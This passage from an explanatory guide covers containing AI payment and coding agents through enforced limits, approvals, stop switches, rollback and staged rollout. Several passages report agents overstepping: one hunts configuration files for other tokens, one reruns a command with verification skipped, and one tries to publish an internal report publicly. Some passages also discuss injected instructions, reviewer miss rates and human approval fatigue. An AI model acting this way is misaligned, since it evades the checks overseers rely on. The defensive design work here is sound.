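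Knight had a $2 million position limit on the account that received the unmatched trades, but the final positions were more than 3,000 times that size. If they had built up at an even pace, Knight would have passed the limit in about a second. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. Knight relied on people watching a screen that didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. Before that, an internal system had sent employees 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them.

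The SEC had adopted a rule to prevent this kind of loss in November 2010. Its market access rule requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to prevent orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a pre-set credit or capital threshold. The controls must also be designed to prevent erroneous orders, such as duplicates or orders that exceed set limits on price or size, individually or over a short period. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. Firms choose the appropriate thresholds themselves, much as UK regulators let banks set their own tolerances.

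Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. In their review, they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but never considered what would happen if the order-sending software malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send bad orders. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule, and Knight paid $12 million to settle it without admitting or denying the findings.

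The Knight case shows that a limit that exists only in a document gives no protection, and that people may be unable to stop a fast failure even while watching it. The wholesaler's $5,000 limit would be equally useless if it appeared only in the agent's instructions. Knight's software followed fixed rules, so the case is not evidence of how a language model behaves.

### A ceiling declared before each run

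Some companies set a new limit for each job. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company based in Hong Kong. The agent calculates salaries and compulsory contributions, checks expense claims and pays the staff each month. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that covers only that month. It specifies:

- which employees' records the agent may use
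- the contribution rates that apply
- which kinds of expenses are eligible, and the maximum amounts
- a ceiling for the combined bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a buffer

Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that the credential doesn't allow. It also keeps salaries and bank account numbers from the agent, which receives only reference codes.

This suits payroll because the company knows roughly what it will owe. If base salaries come to $1 million and the buffer is 5 percent (both figures are invented), an error that doubled everyone's pay would exceed the ceiling, but one that overpaid a single person by $20,000 would not. The ceiling also wouldn't stop the agent from sending the right total to the wrong people, so the other restrictions matter at least as much. The account comes from Terminal 3 itself, which sells this kind of infrastructure,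 and it gives no figures on errors or blocked payments.

The wholesaler's bills vary more, but it could adapt the idea. Each morning, the finance department could add up the approved invoices due that day and set the day's payment limit at that total plus a small buffer. On a quiet day with $500,000 due, a faulty agent could pay out much less than under a fixed limit designed for the busiest day of the year.

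### Where envelopes fail

Some harms are hard to value in money. If the agent emails one supplier's prices to another, the wholesaler may lose a good discount or a supplier's trust, and nobody can estimate that loss for the formula with much confidence. It can help to count the suppliers whose prices an email could reveal. An agent that can open only the order for the current invoice could reveal one supplier's prices, while an agent that can search every order could reveal all of them. If even one such disclosure would be unacceptable, the wholesaler should remove the agent's ability to make it.

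The formula also leaves out losses to other people. In 75 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20 percent of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5 percent. Some investors got worse prices as a result and others got better ones, but Knight's $460 million loss doesn't include any of this.

Limits can also fail when a company splits work between agents. If the wholesaler ran five payments agents under the same limits, each could lose $500,000 in two hours, or $2.5 million in total. They might well fail together if they used the same model. The World Economic Forum recommends authorising cooperating agents as a single system, and some banks already combine limits in this way for people. At Westpac, an Australian bank, a business's daily limit covers all its users and accounts together. In the bank's example, once one user has paid $1,000 and another $500 under a $1,500 limit,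 only users with a security token can make more payments that day. However, one busy agent could use up a shared limit and leave the others waiting.

Splitting a task among agents creates a different problem. In a system Hsu and colleagues describe, one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. Together they can move money, although none has the authority to do the whole job alone. A company that wrote a separate envelope for each agent could miss this, so Hsu and colleagues would describe and test the system as a whole.

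Many envelopes also rest on conditions that nobody checks. Knight's staff believed that the new code was on all eight servers. PocketOS's agent was working on a test copy, but a forgotten token gave it access to the live database. The wholesaler's envelope holds only if someone who can stop the agent is on duty, but that person might be at lunch. The payment tool could require the manager on duty to press a button every half hour and block further payments if nobody does.

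Other conditions change without anyone deciding to take more risk. Hsu and colleagues note that a new model version, an extra tool or a wider credential can each take an agent outside its tested limits. After such a change, they would normally withdraw the assurance until the relevant tests had been repeated. The wholesaler could do the same with its exposure calculation. It should also monitor the account balance. If a customer pays a $2 million bill into the account that the agent pays from, the most the agent could lose rises from $3 million to $5 million.

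## Enforcing limits, stopping the agent and undoing its actions

A limit protects the wholesaler only if something checks each payment against it before money leaves the account. Several systems handle each payment between the model's request and the bank, and each can stop some mistakes but not others.

### One payment from request to bank

Suppose the agent proposes to pay an $8,000 invoice from Northfield Paper (invented, like the wholesaler's other details). The model produces a request containing a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. The surrounding software can force the model to use this format, so the payment tool never receives a sentence where a number belongs. But a correctly formatted request may still contain the wrong supplier's number. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a request's format, meaning and permissions can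 fail independently.

The payment tool then checks the agent's identity. IMDA recommends that every agent have its own identity, which other systems can verify cryptographically, and that a named person or department be accountable for the agent. This keeps unknown programs out and lets the company block the agent without blocking its clerks. The check fails if the agent uses a clerk's login, because nobody can tell which of them made a payment. It also doesn't stop incorrect payments requested by a verified agent.

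IMDA advises that an agent's authority cover only what its task needs, that the agent be unable to pass it on, and that nobody grant an agent more authority than they have themselves. The wholesaler might give its agent a credential that allows only payments to suppliers on file and expires each evening, so a forgotten copy would be useless by the next morning. This protection fails if the agent can find a more powerful credential. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that began searching configuration files for other tokens after a login error.

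A separate program then checks the request against the wholesaler's limits. A person must have confirmed the supplier's account, the invoice must be unpaid and match an order, and the day's total must be within the daily limit. Because the program is outside the agent, as Doshi and colleagues recommend, it can block a forbidden payment whatever led the model to request it. It will still approve a payment to a forger whose account number is already in the supplier's record, and it can't block a request that reaches the bank by another route.

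The agent may also be able to switch the check off. In another of Anthropic's examples, a command to release software failed a check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped verification. The wholesaler's payment tool should not give the agent an option like that.

The $8,000 invoice is over the $5,000 limit, so the request waits for the senior clerk's approval. A careful clerk may notice that the goods never arrived, which no rule about amounts would catch. But the approval offers little protection if the payment details can change afterwards. The payment tool should therefore tie the approval to the amount and account number shown to the clerk, and require a new approval if either changes.

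After approval, the tool sends the payment to the bank with a unique reference. If the bank receives the same reference twice, it can ignore the second request, which prevents some double payments. But if the software creates a new reference for each attempt, the bank will treat a repeat as a new payment.

Finally, the tool logs the request, the result of each check, the clerk's name and the bank's response. IMDA recommends making it impossible to delete records of failures, and Terminal 3, the company with the payroll agent, also logs the actions it blocks. Logs help people repair damage, although they don't prevent it by themselves. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If the wholesaler later finds a false phone number in a supplier's record, it can list the payments that relied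 on that number.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

Writing "never pay more than $5,000 without approval" in the agent's standing instructions would make a forbidden request less likely but, like PocketOS's written rules, wouldn't block it. The model would probably comply nearly every time, and the instruction would be much quicker to add than an enforced limit.

Suppose the model ignores the instruction once in every 1,000 large invoices (an invented rate). The wholesaler receives 20 a day, so it reaches 1,000 in fifty working days. The chance of at least one breach in that time is:

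1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An attacker can improve on these odds by trying many versions of the same trick, and may need only one to work. Doshi and colleagues make this point about safeguards that rely on a model's judgment.

IMDA also prefers fixed controls, partly because different users word their instructions differently. In its case study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" a safeguard that exists only in its instructions. It recommends attempting forbidden actions before launch to confirm that the restrictions work.

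Instructions still reduce the number of bad requests that the rules have to block, and they can cover things that are hard to define exactly, such as a polite tone in emails to suppliers.

### What a sub-agent may do

An agent can start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of its work. The payments agent might start one to read an invoice. If the sub-agent receives a copy of the payments credential, an instruction hidden in the invoice could lead it to release money, although its task was only to read.

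The World Economic Forum's rule is that a sub-agent may do only what both its own permissions and those of the agent that started it allow:

sub-agent's authority = its own permissions ∩ its caller's permissions

The ∩ sign means "only what is in both". If the caller may read invoices and release payments, and the sub-agent may read invoices and search the web, the sub-agent may only read invoices when working for that caller. An agent can't give a sub-agent authority that the agent doesn't have.

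Anthropic points out that a sub-agent receives its task as if it came from the user, so anything the main agent asks for appears authorised, even if the user never wanted it. Anthropic's coding product therefore has a second model check the task when the main agent hands it over, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. The second model also reviews the sub-agent's actions at the end, but can then only add a warning to the results.

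Narrow permissions don't make a sub-agent's results reliable. A read-only sub-agent may still return a forger's account number, and the main agent may use it in a request to change the supplier's record. The rule that a person must confirm new accounts therefore has to apply wherever the number came from.

### Which actions need approval, and what the approver sees

IMDA suggests requiring a person's approval for these kinds of action:

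- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or creating a legal liability
- irreversible actions, such as making payments, sending messages or permanently deleting data
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database that the task doesn't involve
- anything else for which the user has asked to give approval

A payments department couldn't apply this literally, because every payment is on the list. If a clerk at the wholesaler spent one minute on each of the 400 daily payments, the work would take six hours and 40 minutes. Checking only the 20 invoices over $5,000 would allow 20 minutes for each in the same time, so the clerk could check them more carefully.

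An agent needs to ask for approval less often if more of its actions are harmless. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, lets its programmers run coding agents in a sandbox, an isolated area where some commands need no approval.

Companies also need to decide how long an approval lasts. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, which requires new approval in each session before it edits files. Approval of a shell command, a typed instruction to the computer, can last for the whole project. If a later command looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can require approval again even if the user has allowed similar ones. A lasting approval would be a bad idea for payments, since a genuine invoice from Northfield Paper last week is little evidence that this week's is genuine.

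IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests that state the risk, instead of pages of raw logs. For the $8,000 payment, the clerk should see the invoice next to the order, the supplier's usual amounts, who confirmed the account, and any recent change to the supplier's contact details. For high-risk actions, the company can also require a written reason before the clerk approves or rejects.

It is less clear whether the approver should see the agent's own explanation. CodeBuddy describes each complex command in plain language, such as saying that it will copy a database without changing it. This helps people who can't read the command, but a wrong description could mislead them. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before a second model reviews an action, so that a persuasive but mistaken argument can't influence the result. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse when it saw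 the agent's messages and the results of the agent's tool calls. Those tests didn't involve human reviewers, but the wholesaler could reasonably show the clerk facts from its own records and leave out the agent's summary.

### How carefully people approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its requests to take an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93 percent. Most of the requests are probably safe, and a careful person would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code shows them, so they do seem to read some requests closely.

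An experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and told them it was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. In each session, it replaced one approval request with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the dangerous command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

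In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model reviews each action and decides whether it may go ahead. Anthropic gave this reviewer the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The testers blocked only six commands that the reviewer allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to 943.

The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an accounts clerk who approves a false invoice. Anthropic also sells the product and has made auto mode the default on several plans. The result still fits what users do. By June 2026, 62 percent of users had at some point turned off approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

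The reviewer's results in Anthropic's earlier post are less impressive. It wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to tidy up proposed code changes doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports second-hand a much higher miss rate, 81 percent, in a test of deliberately ambiguous cases.

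In another test, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic tried 720 attacks with hidden instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. This is little evidence of how well the reviewer works, because only 0.09 percent succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models even without any approval check.

The 13.6 percent may not apply to the wholesaler's clerk, who sees 20 invoices a day and knows the suppliers, but the wholesaler can measure the clerk's attention directly. The World Economic Forum recommends rotating approvers and giving them regular exercises with cases whose correct answer is known. A manager could add one false invoice a week and set the payment tool to block it. If the clerk approved three of the first ten, the manager would know that the checkpoint was weak. IMDA also suggests tracking how often people reject requests and how fast they respond, since very few rejections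 or very quick responses may mean that they aren't reading the requests.

### Approval by a person, a fixed rule or a second model

The table compares the options for the wholesaler.

| Approver | Suitable for | Main weakness | Use at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Amounts, rates, and lists of suppliers and accounts | Can't judge meaning, and relies on the records being correct | Block payments to accounts that nobody has confirmed |
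| Second model | Large volumes of text that rules can't easily classify | Misses some cases, and may share the agent's faults | Hold emails that may reveal another supplier's prices |
| Person | Rare, costly decisions that need outside information | Attention falls as requests increase, and the person may be away | Call a supplier about new bank details |

It makes sense to apply the fixed rules first, because they take little compute and leave fewer cases for the other checks. The World Economic Forum adds that no critical boundary should depend solely on oversight by AI. Anthropic seems to agree about its own product, since it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* also advises using the feature in isolated environments.

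A second model can also do harm if it can change the agent's work as well as block it. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) tested two reviewing models, each on 96 correct proposals and 96 that broke a rule. When the models could overrule proposals without limits, they sometimes replaced a correct one with a wrong one. A fixed rule limiting when they could overrule raised the share of correct outcomes from 93.75 to 96.88 percent for one model and from 96.35 to 98.96 percent for the other. For the first model, the rule prevented eight mistakes but blocked two useful corrections, and the margin of error for the gain reaches zero. This is modest evidence for letting a second model hold a payment but not change its amount.

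The company must also decide what happens when no approver is available. IMDA recommends refusing the action by default. At the wholesaler, the $8,000 payment would wait until the clerk returned from lunch.

### Who can stop the agent, and how

The World Economic Forum wants each live agent to have a named person on call who can pause it, revoke its access and shut it down safely, and it wants the company to test these abilities before launch. Other people should have them too, because a false alarm usually does much less damage than a slow response. At 50 payments an hour of $5,000 each, a fast failure costs up to about $4,200 a minute, while a false alarm usually delays some suppliers' payments by a few hours. So the wholesaler could let any clerk in the department stop the agent but allow only the accounts manager to restart it.

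The switch that stops an agent has to be outside the agent. If a clerk types "stop" to an agent that makes payments, the message becomes more text in the model's input, and the model may not receive it until the current step ends. Even if the model then stops, its sub-agents may continue and the payment tool may still be working through a queue. The clerk should therefore have a button that acts on the payment tool, which can refuse new requests and hold any payments it hasn't yet sent. An administrator can then revoke the credentials of the agent and its sub-agents, and shut down the software. If the payment tool is faulty, someone must be able to call the bank and block the account.

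The agent should not be able to change these controls. Anthropic's reviewer blocks an agent's attempts to edit its own permission settings, but it would be safer to store the settings where the agent's credentials don't give it access.

Software can also stop an agent automatically. When the reviewer in Claude Code blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software prompts a person, or ends the session if nobody is available. A single false alarm therefore doesn't interrupt the work, but a payments agent should probably get fewer chances. If the payment tool blocks an invoice, the wholesaler would want to block most other ways of paying it too.

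### Half-finished payments

Suppose a clerk presses the button just after the payment tool has sent $8,000 to the bank. The connection closes before the bank's confirmation arrives, so the wholesaler can't tell from its records whether the payment went through. Northfield Paper may receive $16,000 if the agent tries again after the restart, or nothing if everyone assumes the first payment succeeded.

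*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares a blind retry, which creates a duplicate, with reconciliation, which treats the result as unknown until the service provides evidence. At the wholesaler, a clerk would search the bank's records for the payment reference and mark the invoice as paid or unpaid. The agent should not resume work on an invoice until the clerk has done this.

Old approvals cause a similar problem. *Always-On Agents* warns that a restarted agent may repeat actions from before the stop and reuse authority it has already used up. The clerk's approval should therefore cover only one $8,000 payment and expire once the tool has sent it.

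### Ways of undoing an action

Delayed execution is the simplest protection for payments, because cancelling a payment that hasn't left is much easier than recovering one that has. Suppose the payment tool holds every payment for two hours before sending it. If a fault sends every payment to the wrong place and someone freezes the queue within two hours, the wholesaler loses nothing. If it takes three hours, only the first hour's payments have left:

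50 × $5,000 × (3 − 2) = $250,000

Without the delay, the loss would be $750,000. Most suppliers wouldn't notice a two-hour wait. But the delay hardly helps against a false account number that goes unnoticed for ten working days.

Soft deletion applies the same idea to data. The system marks a record as deleted and hides it, but erases it only after a set period. Railway had a 48-hour delay of this kind, but the PocketOS agent's command bypassed it. Soft deletion protects a record only if every way of deleting it includes the delay and the agent can't erase hidden records early.

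A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment, which people can restore later. Restoring one works well for files and settings, but it can be dangerous when the system has affected the outside world. Suppose the wholesaler finds a fault at 3 p.m. and restores its payment records from 10 a.m. Between those times, the agent paid 250 invoices, worth about $500,000 at the average invoice amount. The bank has sent that money, but the restored records show all 250 as unpaid, so the agent could pay them again. Someone needs to compare the records with the bank statement before the agent restarts. It would also help if the payment tool created each payment reference from the invoice number, because the bank could then recognise repeats.

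Backups protect against the loss of the system itself, unless the same command deletes them too, as happened at PocketOS. The wholesaler should keep copies in a separate account that none of the agent's credentials can open, and practise restoring them.

When the earlier state can't be restored, the company may still be able to take a compensating action, such as issuing a refund or sending a corrected email. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* points out that this works only if an opposite action exists and receives the right inputs, which sometimes come from a language model. The compensation can therefore be wrong too. For example, an agent that confuses Northfield Paper with Northfield Packaging may ask the wrong company for the money back.

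### Research on undoing agents' actions

Researchers have tried to build these methods into the software around an agent. *GoEX* (2024), an early example, proposed letting people check an action's results after it had run instead of the model's request beforehand. Its software offered ways to undo the action and to confine the damage. This approach suits actions whose effects are easier to judge than the commands that cause them, but it depends on being able to undo those actions.

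More recent work applies the database idea of a transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or are all cancelled, to agents. Under the definition in *Agentic Transaction* (2026), an agent's task takes effect only if it meets all its conditions. Otherwise, the system reverses or compensates for what the agent has done. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), the 2025 system STRATUS has a related safety property that allows people to roll back an agent's actions.

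*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles reversible and irreversible actions differently. In one example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation to the traveller. Atomix makes the bookings immediately, because it can cancel them, but it holds the email and tells the agent the message is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the email. If everything succeeds, it waits until no earlier task can still affect the same bookings, then sends the email.

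The researchers tested Atomix on simulated retail tasks in which each tool call had a 30 percent chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a duplicate. With Atomix, the agent completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, or 57 percent, while with most other recovery methods it completed 0 to 7 percent. A simpler method, which saves the agent's progress and replays it after a fault, completed 16 of 30, so this test doesn't show that Atomix is better than that method. In a separate test of irreversible emails, Atomix sent all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 invalid ones.

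Atomix would still let an agent pay a forger, because it controls when an action takes effect and doesn't check whether the action is right, although a company can add its own check at the end. It also relies on correct labels, so if someone labels payments as reversible, it will send them immediately. When a task includes two irreversible actions in different systems, one may go through and the other fail. Mohammadi and colleagues say no software at this level can rule this out.

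*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) focuses on tasks in which each step looks harmless. For example, an agent investigating a fault reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to a team's chat channel. The summary may reveal the key, perhaps in a form that a search for the key's original text would miss.

Cordon makes the agent's changes to a private copy of the files and holds its messages in an outbox. It also records which results came from which earlier ones, so it can detect when a message depends on a log containing a secret. When the agent finishes, Cordon checks the whole task, then either makes the changes permanent and sends the approved messages or discards everything. At the wholesaler, this could catch an email to one supplier that includes prices from another supplier's order.

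In 45 risky tasks, Cordon stopped every harmful effect before it became permanent, while existing kinds of defence stopped 14. Chen and colleagues built their own versions of those defences, so the comparison may not reflect how well the original products would do. Despite its perfect score on these 45 cases, Cordon could still miss about 6 percent of similar ones. Rolling back the private copy took a median of about 4 milliseconds, but this works only for changes within Cordon's control. It can't recall a message after sending it.

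Such systems are still unusual. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### What nobody can undo

Some losses remain even if every backup works. *Always-On Agents* notes that payments and messages often can't truly be undone, because they change systems that the agent doesn't own. A late payment can also do lasting harm, since the supplier may already have sold its stock to someone else.

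How much a company can repair after a leak depends on what was leaked. If an agent reveals a password, someone can change it so that the old one is useless. Nobody can do this with a price list or the medical appointment in Doshi and colleagues' example. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated reviewer blocked the attempt. If the report had gone online, Anthropic could have deleted the page, but not any copies people had already made.

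If the wholesaler's agent emails Northfield Paper's prices to Northfield Packaging, the wholesaler can ask Packaging to delete the message, but Packaging will already know what its competitor charges. A company therefore has to prevent such disclosures, either by keeping the information from the agent or by holding the agent's messages until they have been checked.

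## The stages through which a new capability is introduced

The wholesaler can't recall a leaked price list or recover most stolen payments, so it should learn how the agent behaves before the agent can cause either loss. It can do this in seven stages: a replay of past cases, a sandbox, a reports-only stage, previews of proposed changes, a shadow run, a canary release and a wider release. The agent's work is more realistic in the later stages, and some kinds of mistake can appear only then.

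### Replaying past cases

In a replay, the agent processes old cases whose outcomes the company knows, without any connection to live systems. The wholesaler could give it 2,000 of last year's invoices, record what it would have paid, and compare this with what the clerks paid. The test set can also include rare cases, such as duplicate invoices, closed accounts and every forged letter the clerks have caught, in far greater numbers than a normal week would bring. Replays are inexpensive, so the wholesaler can repeat them whenever something changes.

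IMDA recommends running the same tests several times, with small variations, because an agent may respond differently to the same input. Suppose an agent accepts a particular forged letter one time in five. A single run would miss the problem 80 percent of the time, while ten runs would all miss it about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰).

Replays have to use the records as they stood when the clerk handled the case. If the supplier database already contains the corrected account number, the agent has information that the clerk lacked, and its results will look too good. The clerks may also have been wrong, so an agent that agrees with them may be repeating their mistake. The old cases also include only the tricks that somebody noticed.

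### Working in a sandbox

In a sandbox, the agent can carry out its decisions, but only on copies. The wholesaler's agent could edit copied supplier records and send payments to a simulated bank. This would show whether the agent uses its tools in the right order, what it does when the connection to the bank times out, and whether the limits block forbidden payments.

GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, provides something similar for its own agents. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) opened a public preview of Agentic Workflows, which use coding agents for chores such as sorting bug reports and updating documentation. GitHub's *TrialOps* guide describes a command that creates a temporary private repository (a store for a project's code and records), runs a workflow and keeps the output there. Developers can copy a real repository into it so that the agent works with actual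 code, and repeat the run to check whether the results are consistent. One option needs more care because it runs the workflow directly in a chosen repository and creates real entries there.

Developers have to judge how realistic to make a sandbox. IMDA wants it to match the live system as closely as possible, but warns against giving an agent early access to tools that affect the real world. Google and several Singapore agencies faced this choice when they tested agents that control a computer through its screen. One agent checked the safety of chatbots. The testers used real chatbots, some of them in a staging environment, which let them observe how the agent handled usage limits and slow pages. Another agent, which helped people apply for social assistance, often included personal details that the application didn't need. The wholesaler could check its agent's emails for the same fault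 before any are sent.

A sandbox can also fail to isolate the agent, as happened in Google's hacking test when a configuration error left the sandbox connected to the internet. Even an isolated sandbox contains only the difficulties its builders thought to include. The simulated bank will reject a payment only for reasons its programmers knew about, and the real bank may have others.

### Reports and previews

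The agent first works with live data in the report-only stage. It reads the day's invoices and orders and gives a clerk a list of mismatches, but it can't change any records or send anything to anyone else. The wholesaler learns whether the agent can read current invoices and whether its reports save the clerks any time, but not what the agent would do about a mismatch. This stage already carries some risk, because a clerk may believe a wrong report.

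In GitHub's *Safe Rollout* guide, the first step is report-only mode. The next is staged mode, then shadow evaluation if a team needs it, and finally direct changes to the live system.

In staged mode, the agent does all its work, but the software shows a preview of each change instead of making it. According to GitHub's *Staged Mode* guide, the preview includes every field the agent filled in, such as a bug report's title, text and labels. Developers usually start the workflow on a real event, read the preview, adjust the instructions and repeat until the output looks right. They can also apply staged mode to a single kind of output, for example by letting the agent post comments while its proposed code changes remain previews. The wholesaler could similarly let the agent mark invoices as matched but have it show a clerk a preview of each payment, with the supplier, account number and amount.

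Previews are a good way to examine the agent's judgment. But developers who keep adjusting the instructions until a few previews look right may have fitted them only to those cases, so they should finish by previewing new ones. Previews also can't reveal faults that arise when the agent makes the change. Two copies of the payments agent might each propose a sensible payment for the same invoice, and the wholesaler would discover the duplication only when both payments went through.

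Shadow evaluation deals with this second problem. According to GitHub, staged mode shows what the workflow would do, while shadow evaluation tests whether real changes work correctly on a safe substitute for the live system. GitHub considers staged mode usually sufficient when the main risk is poor decisions. It recommends shadow evaluation for faults that arise only when software makes real changes, such as clashes between simultaneous runs, duplicates and missing permissions.

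### Shadow runs

GitHub's term is easy to confuse with "shadow run", which means that the software records the agent's actions without carrying them out. The wholesaler could combine the two. Clerks would pay all 400 daily invoices as usual, while the agent processed the same invoices and sent its payments to a copy of the ledger and a simulated bank. This would include every invoice, in the order and at the pace they arrive, unlike a set of previews.

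GitHub has useful rules for comparing an agent's decisions with what people did later. Teams should save each decision when the agent makes it, instead of reconstructing it from logs. They should also record who or what made each later correction, because some corrections are more trustworthy than others. At the wholesaler, a new account number is good evidence if it came from a clerk who phoned the supplier, but not if a script copied it from an invoice. The substitute system should be simple and temporary, so that nobody begins to rely on it.

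A shadow run can't show how people would react to the agent. Suppose a supplier charges for 12 boxes when the wholesaler ordered ten. The agent writes an email to query the difference, but the clerk pays for ten. The supplier never receives the agent's email, so nobody learns whether it would have apologised, argued or sent a second invoice, which the agent might then have paid as well as the first. A shadow run therefore tests the agent's first action in each case much better than its later ones, which can depend on replies the agent never gets.

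Other systems don't react either. The real bank's fraud checks might block a sudden series of payments from an unfamiliar program, but the simulated bank has no such checks unless someone added them. Forgers have no reason to change their methods, because the agent's decisions don't affect whether they get paid. The clerks are still doing the work themselves, and may check less once the agent does it. The wholesaler could write simulated replies from suppliers, but these would reflect only how their author expects suppliers to behave.

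### Canary releases

In a canary release, the agent handles a small share of real cases from start to finish, and the company compares the results with those for the other cases. This is the first stage in which a mistake by the agent can cost money even if no person acts on it.

Software companies do this routinely. Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for other companies' websites, first tries each new version of its software on its own employees' traffic. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the version then goes to a growing percentage of customers, starting with those who pay nothing. If anything looks wrong, the system can restore the old version automatically.

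CrowdStrike, a security company, had a similar process for new versions of the program it runs on customers' computers. They went to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. But it sent frequent updates to the program's detection rules without these steps. On July 19, 2024, one of these updates crashed the Windows computers that received it. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Ten days later, the number of Windows computers running the program was back to about 99 percent of what it had been before the update.

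CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a fault that had been present for months. A new type of rule could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. In the tests and the earlier live updates, the rules accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never tried to read it. When one of the new rules in July required a particular value, the program tried to read the missing item and Windows crashed.

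CrowdStrike says it trusted the new update partly because four earlier ones had succeeded. None of those had used the 21st item, so they were no evidence about it. The payments agent could build a similarly misleading record if it handled thousands of invoices without ever receiving a change of bank details. A canary release would probably have limited the damage at CrowdStrike, because a crash is quick and obvious. The company now releases each rule update to successively larger groups and waits between them to measure the effects.

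Cloudflare had the same gap between software and settings, which led to two outages within three weeks. On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to detect automated visitors. The system sent the file to every machine on the network, where it exceeded a size limit and made the software fail. The main disruption lasted about three hours according to the timeline Cloudflare (2025) published that day, though *Code Orange* gives two hours and ten minutes. On December 5, a change to a security tool disrupted 28 percent of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare had made the change to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in other software, and such urgency is a common reason for skipping stages.

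In both cases, the change reached the whole network within seconds. By May 2026, Cloudflare was releasing most configuration changes gradually, with automatic rollback. It also changed its software to keep using the last working file if a new one is unreadable.

The November outage is also relevant to canary releases because it shows that a gradual change can still disrupt a whole network. The database change behind the outage was being rolled out gradually. The system produced a new file every five minutes, and the file was bad if the request reached an updated part of the database. Every file went to every machine, so the whole network repeatedly failed and recovered, and the engineers at first suspected an attack.

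Giving an agent a small share of the work limits the damage only if its errors can't affect the rest. Suppose the wholesaler's agent handles 5 percent of invoices but can edit any supplier's record. One bad edit would also misdirect the payments that clerks make to that supplier. When the wholesaler tests record changes, it should therefore choose a few small suppliers and block the agent from editing any other records.

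### Widening one dimension at a time

Financial regulators require firms to decide the size of a launch in advance. Article 8 of the EU's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) concerns the "controlled deployment" of trading algorithms, and Better Regulation's *Article 8 Controlled deployment of algorithms* dates the current version from January 2018. Before an investment firm deploys an algorithm, *Article 8 Controlled deployment of algorithms* requires it to set limits on:

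- the number of financial instruments that the algorithm trades
- the price, value and number of its orders
- the positions it builds up
- the number of trading venues to which it sends orders

The article lets the firm choose the values and includes no rule on when the firm may raise them. Its most useful feature for designers of agents is that it splits the size of a launch into separate quantities, so a firm could let an algorithm trade on more venues without letting it place larger orders.

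IMDA suggests controlling an agent's rollout by limiting who can use it, which tools it has and which systems it can affect. For a payments agent, the size of the payments and the agent's autonomy also matter. The wholesaler could expand use from two trained clerks to the whole department, raise the payment limit from $1,000 to $5,000, or stop requiring approval for every payment.

If the wholesaler made all three changes at once and the error rate rose from 1 to 2 percent, it couldn't easily tell which change was responsible and would probably have to reverse them all. If it made one change at a time, it would know which to reverse first, although a new kind of invoice or a change at the bank could still be the cause.

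Raising several terms at once also increases the exposure faster than people may expect, because the formula multiplies them. Doubling the $5,000 limit would raise the half-hour exposure from $125,000 to $250,000, and doubling the hourly rate as well would raise it to $500,000.

However, separate steps take longer, and some faults appear only when changes are combined. A trial with new suppliers under a $1,000 limit wouldn't show how the agent handles their larger invoices. The wholesaler would have to watch how the agent handled those invoices when it raised the limit, even though it had already tested the agent with those suppliers.

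### GovTech's coding assistants

IMDA describes how GovTech introduced coding agents in phases. GovTech first tested for made-up output, attempts to manipulate the agents and compromised tool connections. In October 2025, it introduced Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, and in April 2026 it added Claude Code.

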